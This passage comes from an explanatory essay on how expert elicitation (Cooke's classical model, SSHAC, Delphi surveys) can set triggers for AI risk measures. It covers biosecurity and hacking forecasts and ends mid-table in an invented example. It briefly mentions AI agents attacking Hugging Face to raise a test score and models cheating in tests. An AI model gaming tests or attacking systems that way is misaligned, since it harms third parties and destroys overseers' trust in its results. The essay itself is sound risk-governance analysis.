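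Each expert then answers privately, so that a senior or talkative colleague doesn't set everyone's starting point. The experts discuss why their answers differ, then revise them, again in private. The analysts combine the revised answers mathematically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure of this kind called IDEA, for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate".

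The experts don't have to agree. Someone who thinks a danger is negligible lowers the combined estimate but can't block it, the way a holdout can block a statement in the IPCC's approval meetings.

### Cooke's classical model

The simplest way to combine experts' answers is to weight them equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the *classical model*, which gives more weight to experts who do well on *seed questions*. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analysts know, or soon will, but the experts don't. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) sets out the two scores that determine the weights.

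The *calibration score* measures whether an expert's percentiles match reality. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Let *p*ᵢ be these expected shares, *s*ᵢ the shares that actually fall in each interval, and *N* the number of seed questions. The discrepancy is

*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

If the expert's percentiles are accurate, *D* approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that an accurate expert would get a discrepancy at least this large by chance. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means the percentiles are very unlikely to be right.

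The *information score* measures how narrow the expert's answers are. The analysts choose a range slightly wider than all the experts' answers to a question. If *r*ᵢ is the fraction of that range which each interval covers, the score for the question is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ), and the analysts average it over the questions. (This version treats every part of the range as equally likely to begin with. Cooke also allows a logarithmic scale.)

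An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, provided that calibration reaches a cutoff. Below the cutoff, the weight is zero.

Suppose three experts each answer 10 seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each range runs from 0 to 100 and each expert gives the same three percentiles every time.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentiles (5th, 50th, 95th) | 20, 50, 80 | 30, 50, 70 | 45, 50, 55 |
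| True answers in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Discrepancy *D* | 0.89 | 3.56 | 15.01 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Weight with a cutoff of 0.01 | 52% | 48% | 0% |

Expert C sounds the most certain, but only four of the ten true answers fell within C's intervals, which should have contained about nine. Expert B was somewhat overconfident but gave narrower intervals than A, and ends up with almost the same weight as A. If A gives a 10% chance that some quantity will exceed a dangerous level and B gives 2%, the combined chance is about 6%.

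In theory, the cutoff also ensures that experts can maximize their expected weight in the long run only by stating the percentiles they really believe. The theory doesn't determine where the cutoff should be, so analysts often choose the value that gives the combined estimate the best scores.

### Does weighting the experts help?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when tested on the same seed questions that had set the weights, which is an easy test to pass. The best test would use the questions the studies were really about, but researchers rarely learn those answers, so Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had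 the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good.

The weighted combinations' advantage came from narrower distributions. They were about twice as informative as the equal-weight combinations, but their calibration scores on new questions were only about 75% as high. That trade-off might be acceptable for planning an average budget, but someone who fears an extreme outcome has more reason to hesitate, because a distribution that is too narrow makes extremes look less likely than they are.

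Earlier tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. Those researchers left out one seed question at a time, and Cooke objects that this is unfair to performance weights. Leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the combination used to predict the answer.

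Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) looked only at the accuracy of central estimates. Compared with averaging the experts' medians, using the median of a performance-weighted distribution improved predictions by 43%, and using the median of an equally weighted one improved them by 29%. Equal weighting therefore gave about two-thirds of the benefit without ranking the experts. Cooke is testing his own method in both papers, though he has published the data so that others can check. Equal weights may be the better choice for a dispute as political as the one over AI, because with performance weights a government could have to explain why its best-known skeptic had a weight of zero.

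### The tail of the ice-sheet estimate

The IPCC's 2021 warning about a sea-level rise of nearly 2 meters drew on an elicitation that used Cooke's method. In that elicitation, 22 ice-sheet experts met in early 2018 for two-day workshops, one in Washington and one near London (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*). Oppenheimer had criticized the IPCC in 2007 for leaving out this kind of expert judgment.

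The experts discussed the questions together, then spent six to eight hours alone answering 16 seed questions and estimating how much ice Greenland and the two Antarctic ice sheets would gain or lose at two levels of warming. The next day they saw preliminary results, and few changed their answers. Only eight of the 22 experts reached the calibration cutoff of 0.01. A stricter cutoff gave the best scores but would have left just two experts, so the researchers used 0.01 to keep both workshops represented.

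Bamber and colleagues combined the results with estimates for other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warming water:

| Warming by 2100 | Rise from ice sheets, median | Rise from ice sheets, 95th percentile | Total rise, median | Total rise, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.26 meters | 0.81 meters | 0.69 meters | 1.26 meters |
| 5°C | 0.51 meters | 1.78 meters | 1.11 meters | 2.38 meters |

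These figures would help the port that should build its sea wall higher only if the chance of a rise of about 2 meters is above 10%. With 5°C of warming, the 83rd percentile is 1.74 meters and the 95th is 2.38, so the chance of more than 2 meters is between 5% and 17%, probably around 10%. With 2°C, it is below 1%. If the planners give the hotter world a one-in-five chance and otherwise expect 2°C, the overall chance is 2 to 3%. That is below the port's threshold, so it should not build the extra height yet, but the operator of a coastal nuclear plant with a threshold of 1% should.

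The experts also judged whether extreme outcomes would occur together. For example, if ice flows off Greenland unusually fast, its surface may also melt unusually fast. Accounting for these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. AI risk models need the same correction, because a developer whose containment fails may well have weak monitoring too.

Bamber and colleagues found that uncertainty about the ice sheets had grown since a similar exercise in 2012, as researchers discovered new ways for ice to collapse. So a policymaker who waits for more research to narrow the range of estimates may see it widen instead.

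The percentiles look more precise than they are. They depend on eight people's judgments, and the researchers had to remove some answers because one expert had misread the baseline and another had used different definitions. Specialists misunderstood a question about melting ice after a day of discussion, so a question about "loss of control" needs even more care.

### Defensible interpretations of earthquakes

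The nuclear industry has a procedure that comes closer to seeking agreement on what is possible. In the 1980s, two major studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States reached significantly different results, largely because experts interpreted limited data differently. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which produced a standard process in 1997.

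A SSHAC study tries to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range runs to the outer limits of what a specialist could defend. There are four levels of study, which differ in cost and complexity. At level 3, the work goes as follows:

- A technical integration team gathers the relevant data and models, with help from a workshop of specialists.
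- At a second workshop, proponents of rival models defend them against each other and against the team's questions.
- The team builds a *logic tree*, in which each branch is a possible model with a weight, and presents a draft at a third workshop.
- A peer review panel follows the study from start to finish, challenges the team, and must confirm in a letter that the team considered the full range of views.

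The team's members are not supposed to argue for their favorite models. A seismologist who doubts that an old fault could still cause earthquakes can agree that the idea is defensible and should have a branch. This resembles Birch's meta-consensus.

The guidelines also require the team to distinguish live possibilities from bare ones. The team must leave out any interpretation it considers indefensible, rather than give it a tiny weight for the sake of inclusiveness. The guidelines also warn against excluding too much. Experts who consider only published models may produce a range that is too narrow, as happened with the IPCC's sea-level table in 2007.

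SSHAC then goes further than Birch, because analysts can use the weights to calculate how likely the ground is to shake by a certain amount in any given year. Engineers can compare the result with the strength of a reactor building. A model's proponents can argue for it but have no veto, because the team sets the weights.

As the guidelines acknowledge, no quantitative test can show that a team has captured the full range, so confidence in the result depends on how well the team followed the procedure and whether the reviewers agree. Whoever chooses the team and the reviewers has a lot of influence.

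*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* present different models of AI progress. In an AI version of the process, each side might defend its model before a team that belongs to neither camp. The team would find it much harder to set the weights than seismologists do, because AI has no long record of disasters. But the team could at least publish which interpretations it found defensible and why, and a government could use that list to decide which dangers need a trigger.

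### Biological risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the largest elicitation on how AI might help people make biological weapons. In the 2025 study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that an accident or attack by people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They also said how their estimates would change under various conditions.

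| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

These answers are in the form a trigger needs. Suppose such an epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage. If AI could help half of non-experts make influenza, the safeguards and screening would cut the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, preventing about $8.5 billion of expected damage a year.

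The troubleshooting test was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 outscored individual virologists. Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that o3 had matched it by April 2025, months after the survey. A government that had scheduled its safeguards by the forecast would have been more than five years late. It would have done better to tie the trigger to the test score and use the experts only to judge what the score meant.

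It is less clear whether they judged that correctly. If the conditional answers were right, the annual risk should have been about 1.5% once o3 passed the test. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 people by the same institute. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups had different members, so nobody necessarily changed their mind. One possible explanation is that people who expected the milestone after 2030 imagined that a world that reached it early would also be changing much faster in other ways.

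The 77 respondents also predicted the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices that Hong and colleagues ran. This time they erred in the opposite direction:

| Novices who complete the core laboratory tasks | With the internet only | With AI models too |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
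| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists did worst, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it is to learn. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked how high the risk would be if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, and the median estimate rose to 0.7%.

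Respondents' estimates varied widely around the median. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk below 0.005% and a quarter put it above 1%. If an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, a measure that halved the risk would be worth $1.5 billion a year at the median estimate, but $25 million at 0.005%. A trigger that requires skeptics' agreement should therefore use the lower estimates, and elicitations run for this purpose should publish every respondent's answer.

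*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a different method and reaches a similar estimate. It puts the annual risk at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% with help from AI. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the Forecasting Research Institute also helped run a survey for that report, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

### Models of hacking risk

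*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that an expert panel on hacking can consult decades of breach reports and databases of software flaws, while sophisticated modern biological attacks have almost never happened. Because experts on biological risk have so few past cases to study, it matters more to train them and record exactly where they disagree.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) tried to turn AI models' test scores into estimates of real harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* developed this into a general method. Analysts break an attack into parts, such as the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed, and how much damage they do. The analysts then ask experts how each part would change if attackers had a model with a given level of ability.

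Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals attempt one kind of break-in 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If experts think a model that can solve a certain class of test problems would raise the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $15 million, and a safeguard that cancels this effect is worth up to $5 million a year. In practice, experts give a range for each number. A *Monte Carlo simulation* then draws a value from each range thousands of times to produce a distribution of total damage, including unlikely but extreme losses.

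The method can cover only the attacks its designers thought of. A 2025 model of criminal break-ins might have left out the attack on Hugging Face, because the attackers were AI agents trying to improve a test score.

Gathering human experts is slow, so researchers have begun to use AI models as stand-ins. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* runs a simulated Delphi survey of AI "experts" alongside its human panel, and *Scalable Delphi* focuses on this approach. A simulated panel could answer within hours, which would be valuable to a company in OpenAI's position when it had to decide about Astra within weeks. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But he says researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to other kinds of question, including conditional ones, and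 a trigger depends on conditional questions. Ten simulated experts running on the same model also share its blind spots, so they should not count as ten independent opinions.

### Which way forecasters err

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and the public for forecasts about AI. It asks about events in the near future, so its members soon learn how accurate they were. Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP member, scored 18 months of AI forecasts from the panel and elsewhere. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

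Some of the misses were large. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel also expected AI to take until the end of 2026 to reach 80% reliability on software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them.

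Not every forecast was too slow. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 in another survey was 40%, which was almost exactly right. That survey's largest error was on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where AI did 20 percentage points better than the median forecast. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

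Forecasters have therefore tended to expect AI to pass tests later than it did, while those who predicted the results of the laboratory trial overestimated how much AI would help people in practice. Developers should expect models to reach capability thresholds earlier than panels predict, and prepare safeguards sooner. But a panel's estimate of the resulting harm could be wrong in either direction, so doubling every estimate of danger would be the wrong correction.

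Most of the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were superforecasters who assumed that the world changes slowly. So far, that assumption has led to poor forecasts of AI capabilities and better forecasts of the economy. No result has settled whether it holds for catastrophes.

### Why scores can't discipline forecasts of catastrophe

Forecasters can learn from their errors only if somebody scores their forecasts. A *proper scoring rule* gives people the best expected score when they state what they really believe. The best-known is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

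Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 10% chance. If she says 10%, her score will be 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so she expects 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she says 0% to seem calm, she expects 0.10. If she says 30% to get attention, she expects 0.13. More generally, someone who believes *q* and says *p* expects a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

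Nothing she says can change the last term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Honesty is therefore the best policy.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't work if the event would leave nobody to do the scoring. A forecaster who gives human extinction a probability of *p* can be scored only if it doesn't happen, and her score is then *p*². She gets the lowest, and therefore best, score by answering zero, whatever she believes. Questions about 2100 have a similar problem because most of today's forecasters won't be alive to see the result.

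Forecasts of survivable disasters are also hard to score if the disasters are rare. The biology experts' estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% differ by a factor of five, but a year without an epidemic is very likely under both. Even if the annual risk were 1.5%, there would be about a 5% chance of getting through 200 years without one. The reward for honesty is also tiny. Someone who believes 1.5% and says 0.3% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.00014, a penalty that a grant or a job could far outweigh. And if governments adopt the safeguards, nobody will learn what would have happened without them.

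Analysts can score people on questions whose answers become known and hope that the skill carries over to questions whose answers don't. The laboratory trial allowed a small test of this. Before the trial, the 15 people who predicted its results best put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. Afterward, they put it at 0.10%. Predicting the trial well did not mean that they agreed about the outbreak risk. A quarter of them had initially put it below 0.01%, and a quarter above 0.7%.

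Cooke's model has the same limit, because it rewards honesty only on the seed questions. An expert with a stake in the outcome could answer all of them truthfully, receive a high weight, and then exaggerate or play down the danger under study.

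## Delphi surveys

Few of the ice-sheet experts changed their answers when Bamber and colleagues showed them the group's preliminary results. The organizers of a Delphi survey usually hope that experts will change their answers. They ask the same questions several times, tell everyone how the others answered, and see where the group settles. They don't weight experts by past accuracy.

### Seven experts and the bombing of America

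RAND ran the first of these experiments for the US Air Force around 1951. According to *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), the experts had to think like a Soviet planner choosing targets in American industry. They estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount.

The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After five questionnaires, the range had narrowed to 167 to 360, so the highest answer was about twice the lowest instead of 100 times.

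The work stayed secret for about a decade, until Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They said the purpose of the method was to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. The experiment showed that the method could produce a consensus, but not that the consensus was reliable, because nobody ever learned the right answer.

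Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists three basic features of the method:

- *Anonymity:* participants see each other's opinions but not who holds them, so a junior analyst can contradict a famous one.
- *Controlled feedback:* the organizers run several rounds and begin each new one by reporting the last, usually as a statistical summary.
- *A statistical group answer:* the result is a number such as the median, so nobody has to sign a joint statement.

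Helmer's later account, *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), adds a rule that many surveys copied. After each round, the organizers find the range containing the middle half of the answers and invite anyone outside it to defend their answer or reconsider. People inside the range don't have to defend theirs, so holding an unusual view takes more work than holding a common one.

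### Learning or giving in

Answers in a Delphi survey nearly always converge. Dalkey found that the spread usually shrank with every round, and most between the first and second. The answers he could check also became more accurate. People might converge because they learn from each other, or because they would rather not stand out.

Another RAND researcher, Harold Sackman, thought it was mostly the second. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) counted a consensus as authentic only if people had reached it by exchanging information and arguing. He pointed to Dalkey's own finding that people converged just as much when they saw only the group's median as when they also saw the reasons behind the answers. This makes it hard to believe that the reasons were persuading people.

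Sackman also drew on two experiments from the 1930s. In one, people sat in a dark room and judged how far a point of light was moving. The light was fixed, but their estimates drew together within a few rounds once they could hear each other. In the other, people forecast the membership of the American Communist Party:

| What people knew about earlier membership | Range of the middle half of forecasts |
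|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| The correct figures | 33,000 to 38,000 |
| Figures five times too high | 160,000 to 180,000 |

The false figures produced agreement as close as the true ones did, so anyone who sees only the final spread of a Delphi survey can't tell whether true or false figures produced the agreement.

Sackman made a good case that convergence proves little, but his case that Delphi doesn't work was weaker. Neither of those experiments was a Delphi survey. He also described a panel that converged after four rounds on Adlai Stevenson as the winner of the 1952 presidential election, which Dwight Eisenhower won easily, but this was only one forecast. He admitted that he had not proved most Delphi results unreliable.

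Later research was more favorable to the method. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple combination of people's separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and about the same in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and about the same in two. Many of these studies used students answering questions with known answers, so they are weaker evidence of how well experts can judge an unprecedented danger.

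Delphi surveys can improve accuracy even if many participants only follow the group. If the people who know most about a question change their answers least, and those who are guessing change most, the group's answer can move toward theirs, but this doesn't help if everyone is guessing.

Rowe and Wright also ran an experiment that partly separates learning from conformity. People who received each other's reasons changed their forecasts less than people who received only statistics, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. However, in a 2011 experiment by Fergus Bolger and colleagues, the majority's position was still the strongest influence on whether people changed their minds. An organizer who wants people to learn should therefore circulate reasons, and shouldn't be disappointed if the answers still differ.

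### Losing the worst case

An American defense planner in 1951 would have wanted to know how few bombs might be enough. One of RAND's experts first estimated 50, but by the final round no expert's estimate was below 167. The expert may have found a mistake in the first estimate. But if the expert merely gave in to the group, the survey lost the answer that mattered most to the planner.

The same thing can happen with probabilities. Suppose eight experts put a danger at 1% and a ninth puts it at 19%. The average is 3%, so a measure with an action threshold of 2% is justified if all nine opinions deserve equal weight. If the ninth expert gives in and says 1%, the average falls to 1% and the measure no longer looks justified, although nobody has learned anything about the danger. The median is 1% in both cases, so a survey that reports only the median would hide the ninth expert's estimate even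 before it changed.

Conformity can also mislead in the other direction, because a skeptic may raise an estimate to match the group without accepting that the danger is a real possibility. This matters a great deal for a trigger that depends on what skeptics concede. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, skeptics barely changed their minds after eight weeks of argument. If skeptics on a Delphi panel agreed with the group after two short questionnaires, it would be reasonable to suspect that they did so out of fatigue.

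Sackman thought fatigue was common. He wrote that by the third or fourth round, even die-hards tend to give in to spare everyone another tedious run through the same items. When he timed himself as a panelist in one survey, he averaged 19 seconds on each of 207 questions. Organizers can reduce this problem by asking fewer questions, publishing the first-round answers beside the final ones, and asking people who change their minds to say why.

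### Turoff's policy Delphi

In 1969, Murray Turoff introduced a version called the *policy Delphi*, which is meant to produce the strongest possible opposing views on a policy question rather than consensus. Turoff believed that such questions have no experts, "only informed advocates and referees", and that a decision-maker wants to see the options and the evidence for each rather than have a group make the decision.

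A policy Delphi usually involves 10 to 50 people and precedes the work of a committee. The organizers first define the issue and the options. Participants give their initial positions, and the organizers identify where they disagree. In the next round, participants explain the assumptions and facts behind their positions. They then judge each other's arguments and finally reconsider the options. The process ideally takes five rounds, but organizers often need only three or four if they draft the obvious issues and options themselves.

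Participants rate each supporting argument separately on its importance and on their confidence in it. The confidence scale has four levels, from "certain" to "unreliable", which describe how far someone would rely on the claim when making a decision. For example, rating a claim "risky" means they wouldn't base a decision on it alone. There is no neutral option, but participants can decline to judge.

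This would suit a dispute about AI. A skeptic could say that evidence of models cheating in tests is very important but a risky basis for predicting a catastrophe. That answer is much more informative than a low probability because it shows what the skeptic grants and what further evidence might help. The organizers can also track subgroups to see whether opinions divide by profession or employer.

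### A rule for declaring disagreement

In the 1980s, researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the *RAND/UCLA appropriateness method* for deciding when a medical procedure is appropriate. A panel, typically of nine clinicians, first reads a review of the evidence. Each member then rates the procedure for many specific kinds of patient on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 to 3 means the expected harms outweigh the benefits, and 7 to 9 means the benefits outweigh the harms by enough to make the procedure worth doing, leaving cost aside.

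The panelists rate everything privately, then meet. Each sees their own ratings and the anonymous distribution of the others'. A moderator leads a discussion of the differences but isn't supposed to push the panelists toward agreement, and then everyone rates the procedure again. This is a modified Delphi because the panelists talk face to face.

Under the RAND/UCLA rule, a panel of nine is in disagreement if at least three people rate a procedure 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. The procedure then counts as uncertain for that kind of patient, whatever the median is. If the ratings are 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, the median is 7 and two-thirds of the panel think the procedure is appropriate. An ordinary survey might report this as moderate support, but under the rule it is a disagreement.

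A panel on AI could use the same scale to rate whether ignoring a particular danger would be irresponsible. The rule would make it harder for an organizer to hide a serious split behind a median. It would also stop one or two holdouts from blocking a result, since three are needed to create a disagreement. That is only fair if the panel has enough skeptics, because with just two, the organizers could announce agreement even if both objected.

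### What counts as consensus

Most organizers use a simpler rule and declare consensus when a certain percentage of the panel agrees. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* covers 287 surveys, of which 232 used a percentage. The most common cutoffs were 70% (87 surveys), 80% (67) and 75% (49).

These cutoffs are mostly conventions. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* explains that its organizers chose 75% because that was the median cutoff in an earlier review of 100 surveys. They didn't need to consider whether it would be worse to set the cutoff too high or too low, but the designers of a trigger for AI risk measures would.

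A percentage also doesn't show who disagreed. With a cutoff of 80%, a panel can reach consensus that a danger is a live possibility even if every skeptic disagrees, as long as skeptics make up no more than a fifth of the panel. That result would not be agreement on possibility, so the organizers should identify the skeptics before the first round and report their answers separately.

Many organizers don't set the cutoff for consensus in advance. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* compares several reviews of published surveys. In three of them, only 43 to 47% of the surveys had defined consensus beforehand. In a fourth, by Ivan Diamond and colleagues, 89% of the surveys that defined consensus did so beforehand, or about 65% of all the surveys reviewed. One review found cutoffs as low as 20%.

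### How an organizer can steer the result

An organizer who sets the cutoff for consensus after the panel has answered can easily choose the conclusion. Suppose 72% of a panel agree that a model might help someone make a weapon. The organizer can announce a consensus by setting the cutoff at 70%, or announce that experts are divided by setting it at 75%. Dozens of published surveys have used each cutoff, so the organizer could cite precedent for either choice.

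The choice of panel can matter even more, as a dispute about COVID-19 shows. In 2022, Jeffrey Lazarus and colleagues published a Delphi consensus in *Nature* on how to end the disease as a threat to public health, based on a panel of 386 experts from more than 100 countries. Two years later, Kasper Kepp, John Ioannidis and others accused the organizers of stacking the panel. By their count, at least 35% of its core group had campaigned to eliminate the virus, and hardly any had declared this in the paper. Some of the critics were themselves prominent opponents of strict pandemic measures. Campaigning for a policy doesn't make an expert wrong, but readers needed to know about it to judge the consensus. A survey about AI would need the same disclosure from people who work for AI developers or campaign against them.

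The wording and order of questions can also bias answers. Some experts surveyed for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* felt inclined to give each successive task a higher probability because the tasks were arranged in order of increasing difficulty. Only seven people finished the exercise, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood the question.

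Organizers often rewrite statements between rounds. In the stroke survey, they revised any statement that had failed to reach consensus and sent it out again. Rewriting can clear up an ambiguity, but it can also remove whatever people objected to, until the panel agrees on something too weak to matter. "AI could help people make biological weapons" will get more support than "this model could help a novice make a virus", but only the second can trigger a measure for a particular model.

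Finally, the organizers control the feedback. In 1971 Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant described a survey on teacher education in Virginia in which they deliberately misreported the group's opinion of one item. People who had first given it a low rating later rated it well above average. Few organizers would lie like this, but they still choose which comments to pass on and how to summarize them. Linstone and Turoff list a more ordinary failure, in which organizers ignore disagreements and discouraged dissenters drop out, leaving an artificial consensus.

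An outside group could check for most of these problems if the organizers registered the panel, questions and cutoff before the first round, then published all the anonymous answers from each round.

### Delphi surveys on AI

The largest Delphi survey on AI risk is Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They considered 24 risks and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers and each other's comments.

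The participants made one set of estimates for a future with no additional measures against AI risks and another for a future with "pragmatic" ones:

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no additional measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |
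| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

Without additional measures, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and even with them it was at least 5% for all 24.

There are several reasons to treat these high numbers cautiously. People rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be especially worried about those risks. Their definition of catastrophe also covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and privacy, so two people who both said 20% may have been imagining different events. During a pilot, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. They warn that small changes to the definition could move a risk above or below 10%.

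The averages also don't show how sharply participants differed over the chance of a catastrophe, which is the disagreement that matters most here. Their views of the typical harm were fairly close. A trigger based on skeptics' agreement would need the low estimates, which somebody could extract from the data the researchers have published.

Saeri and colleagues set a strict rule for consensus, but only on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to match the median exactly. For most risks, participants reached consensus that the developers of general-purpose AI had a high or primary responsibility. The researchers applied no cutoff to the severity of the risks, because each answer was a spread of probabilities, not a single rating. The survey therefore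 does not establish a consensus that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used Turoff's approach in a much smaller survey, reported in *Governing rapid technological change*. In two rounds in mid-2024, they asked officials, academics, think tanks and a few people from industry about European AI policy. Of the 203 people invited, 29 responded, only 12 of them in both rounds. The researchers called 80% agreement high, 70% medium and 60% low. Participants agreed that the future of European regulation depends more on enforcement than on the technical details of the law. They also tended to think that the most desirable policies, such as giving citizens a larger role, were less likely to happen.

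Ojanen and colleagues let new people join in the second round and gave participants only a general account of the first, so the survey put little pressure on anyone to conform. It also gave people little chance to answer each other's arguments, which is a large part of a policy Delphi's purpose.

None of these surveys included a question about whether a danger is plausible enough to act on. Saeri and colleagues asked how likely and severe the harms were and which ones worried people most. Ojanen and colleagues asked which policies were likely, desirable, feasible and important. A participant who gave AI misalignment a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe may think that ignoring it would be irresponsible or that the whole idea is speculation, and readers can't tell which from the number.

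Organizers could easily write the missing question by naming a specific danger and asking whether it would be irresponsible to ignore it in a decision. They could also ask for the strongest piece of evidence on each side and, separately, for a probability. A skeptic could then agree that ignoring the danger would be irresponsible while giving it a probability of 0.5%, and would have no reason to move either answer closer to anyone else's.

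## One disagreement run through all three procedures

The same opinions can lead to different decisions depending on the procedure that collects them. In this invented example, ten experts privately estimate the probability that a new AI model has a dangerous capability:

0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%

The developer is considering the $0.2 billion safeguard from the earlier calculations. For simplicity, we assume the $100 billion loss will follow if the model has the capability and nobody acts. The action threshold is 0.4% if the developer must act now or never, and 3.8% if a test will show whether the model has the capability, but only after a tenth of the loss has occurred.

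### Four ways to combine the numbers

In a structured elicitation, analysts combine the ten answers, and they can choose how:

| Method | Combined estimate | Above 0.4%? | Above 3.8%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.0% | Yes | Yes |
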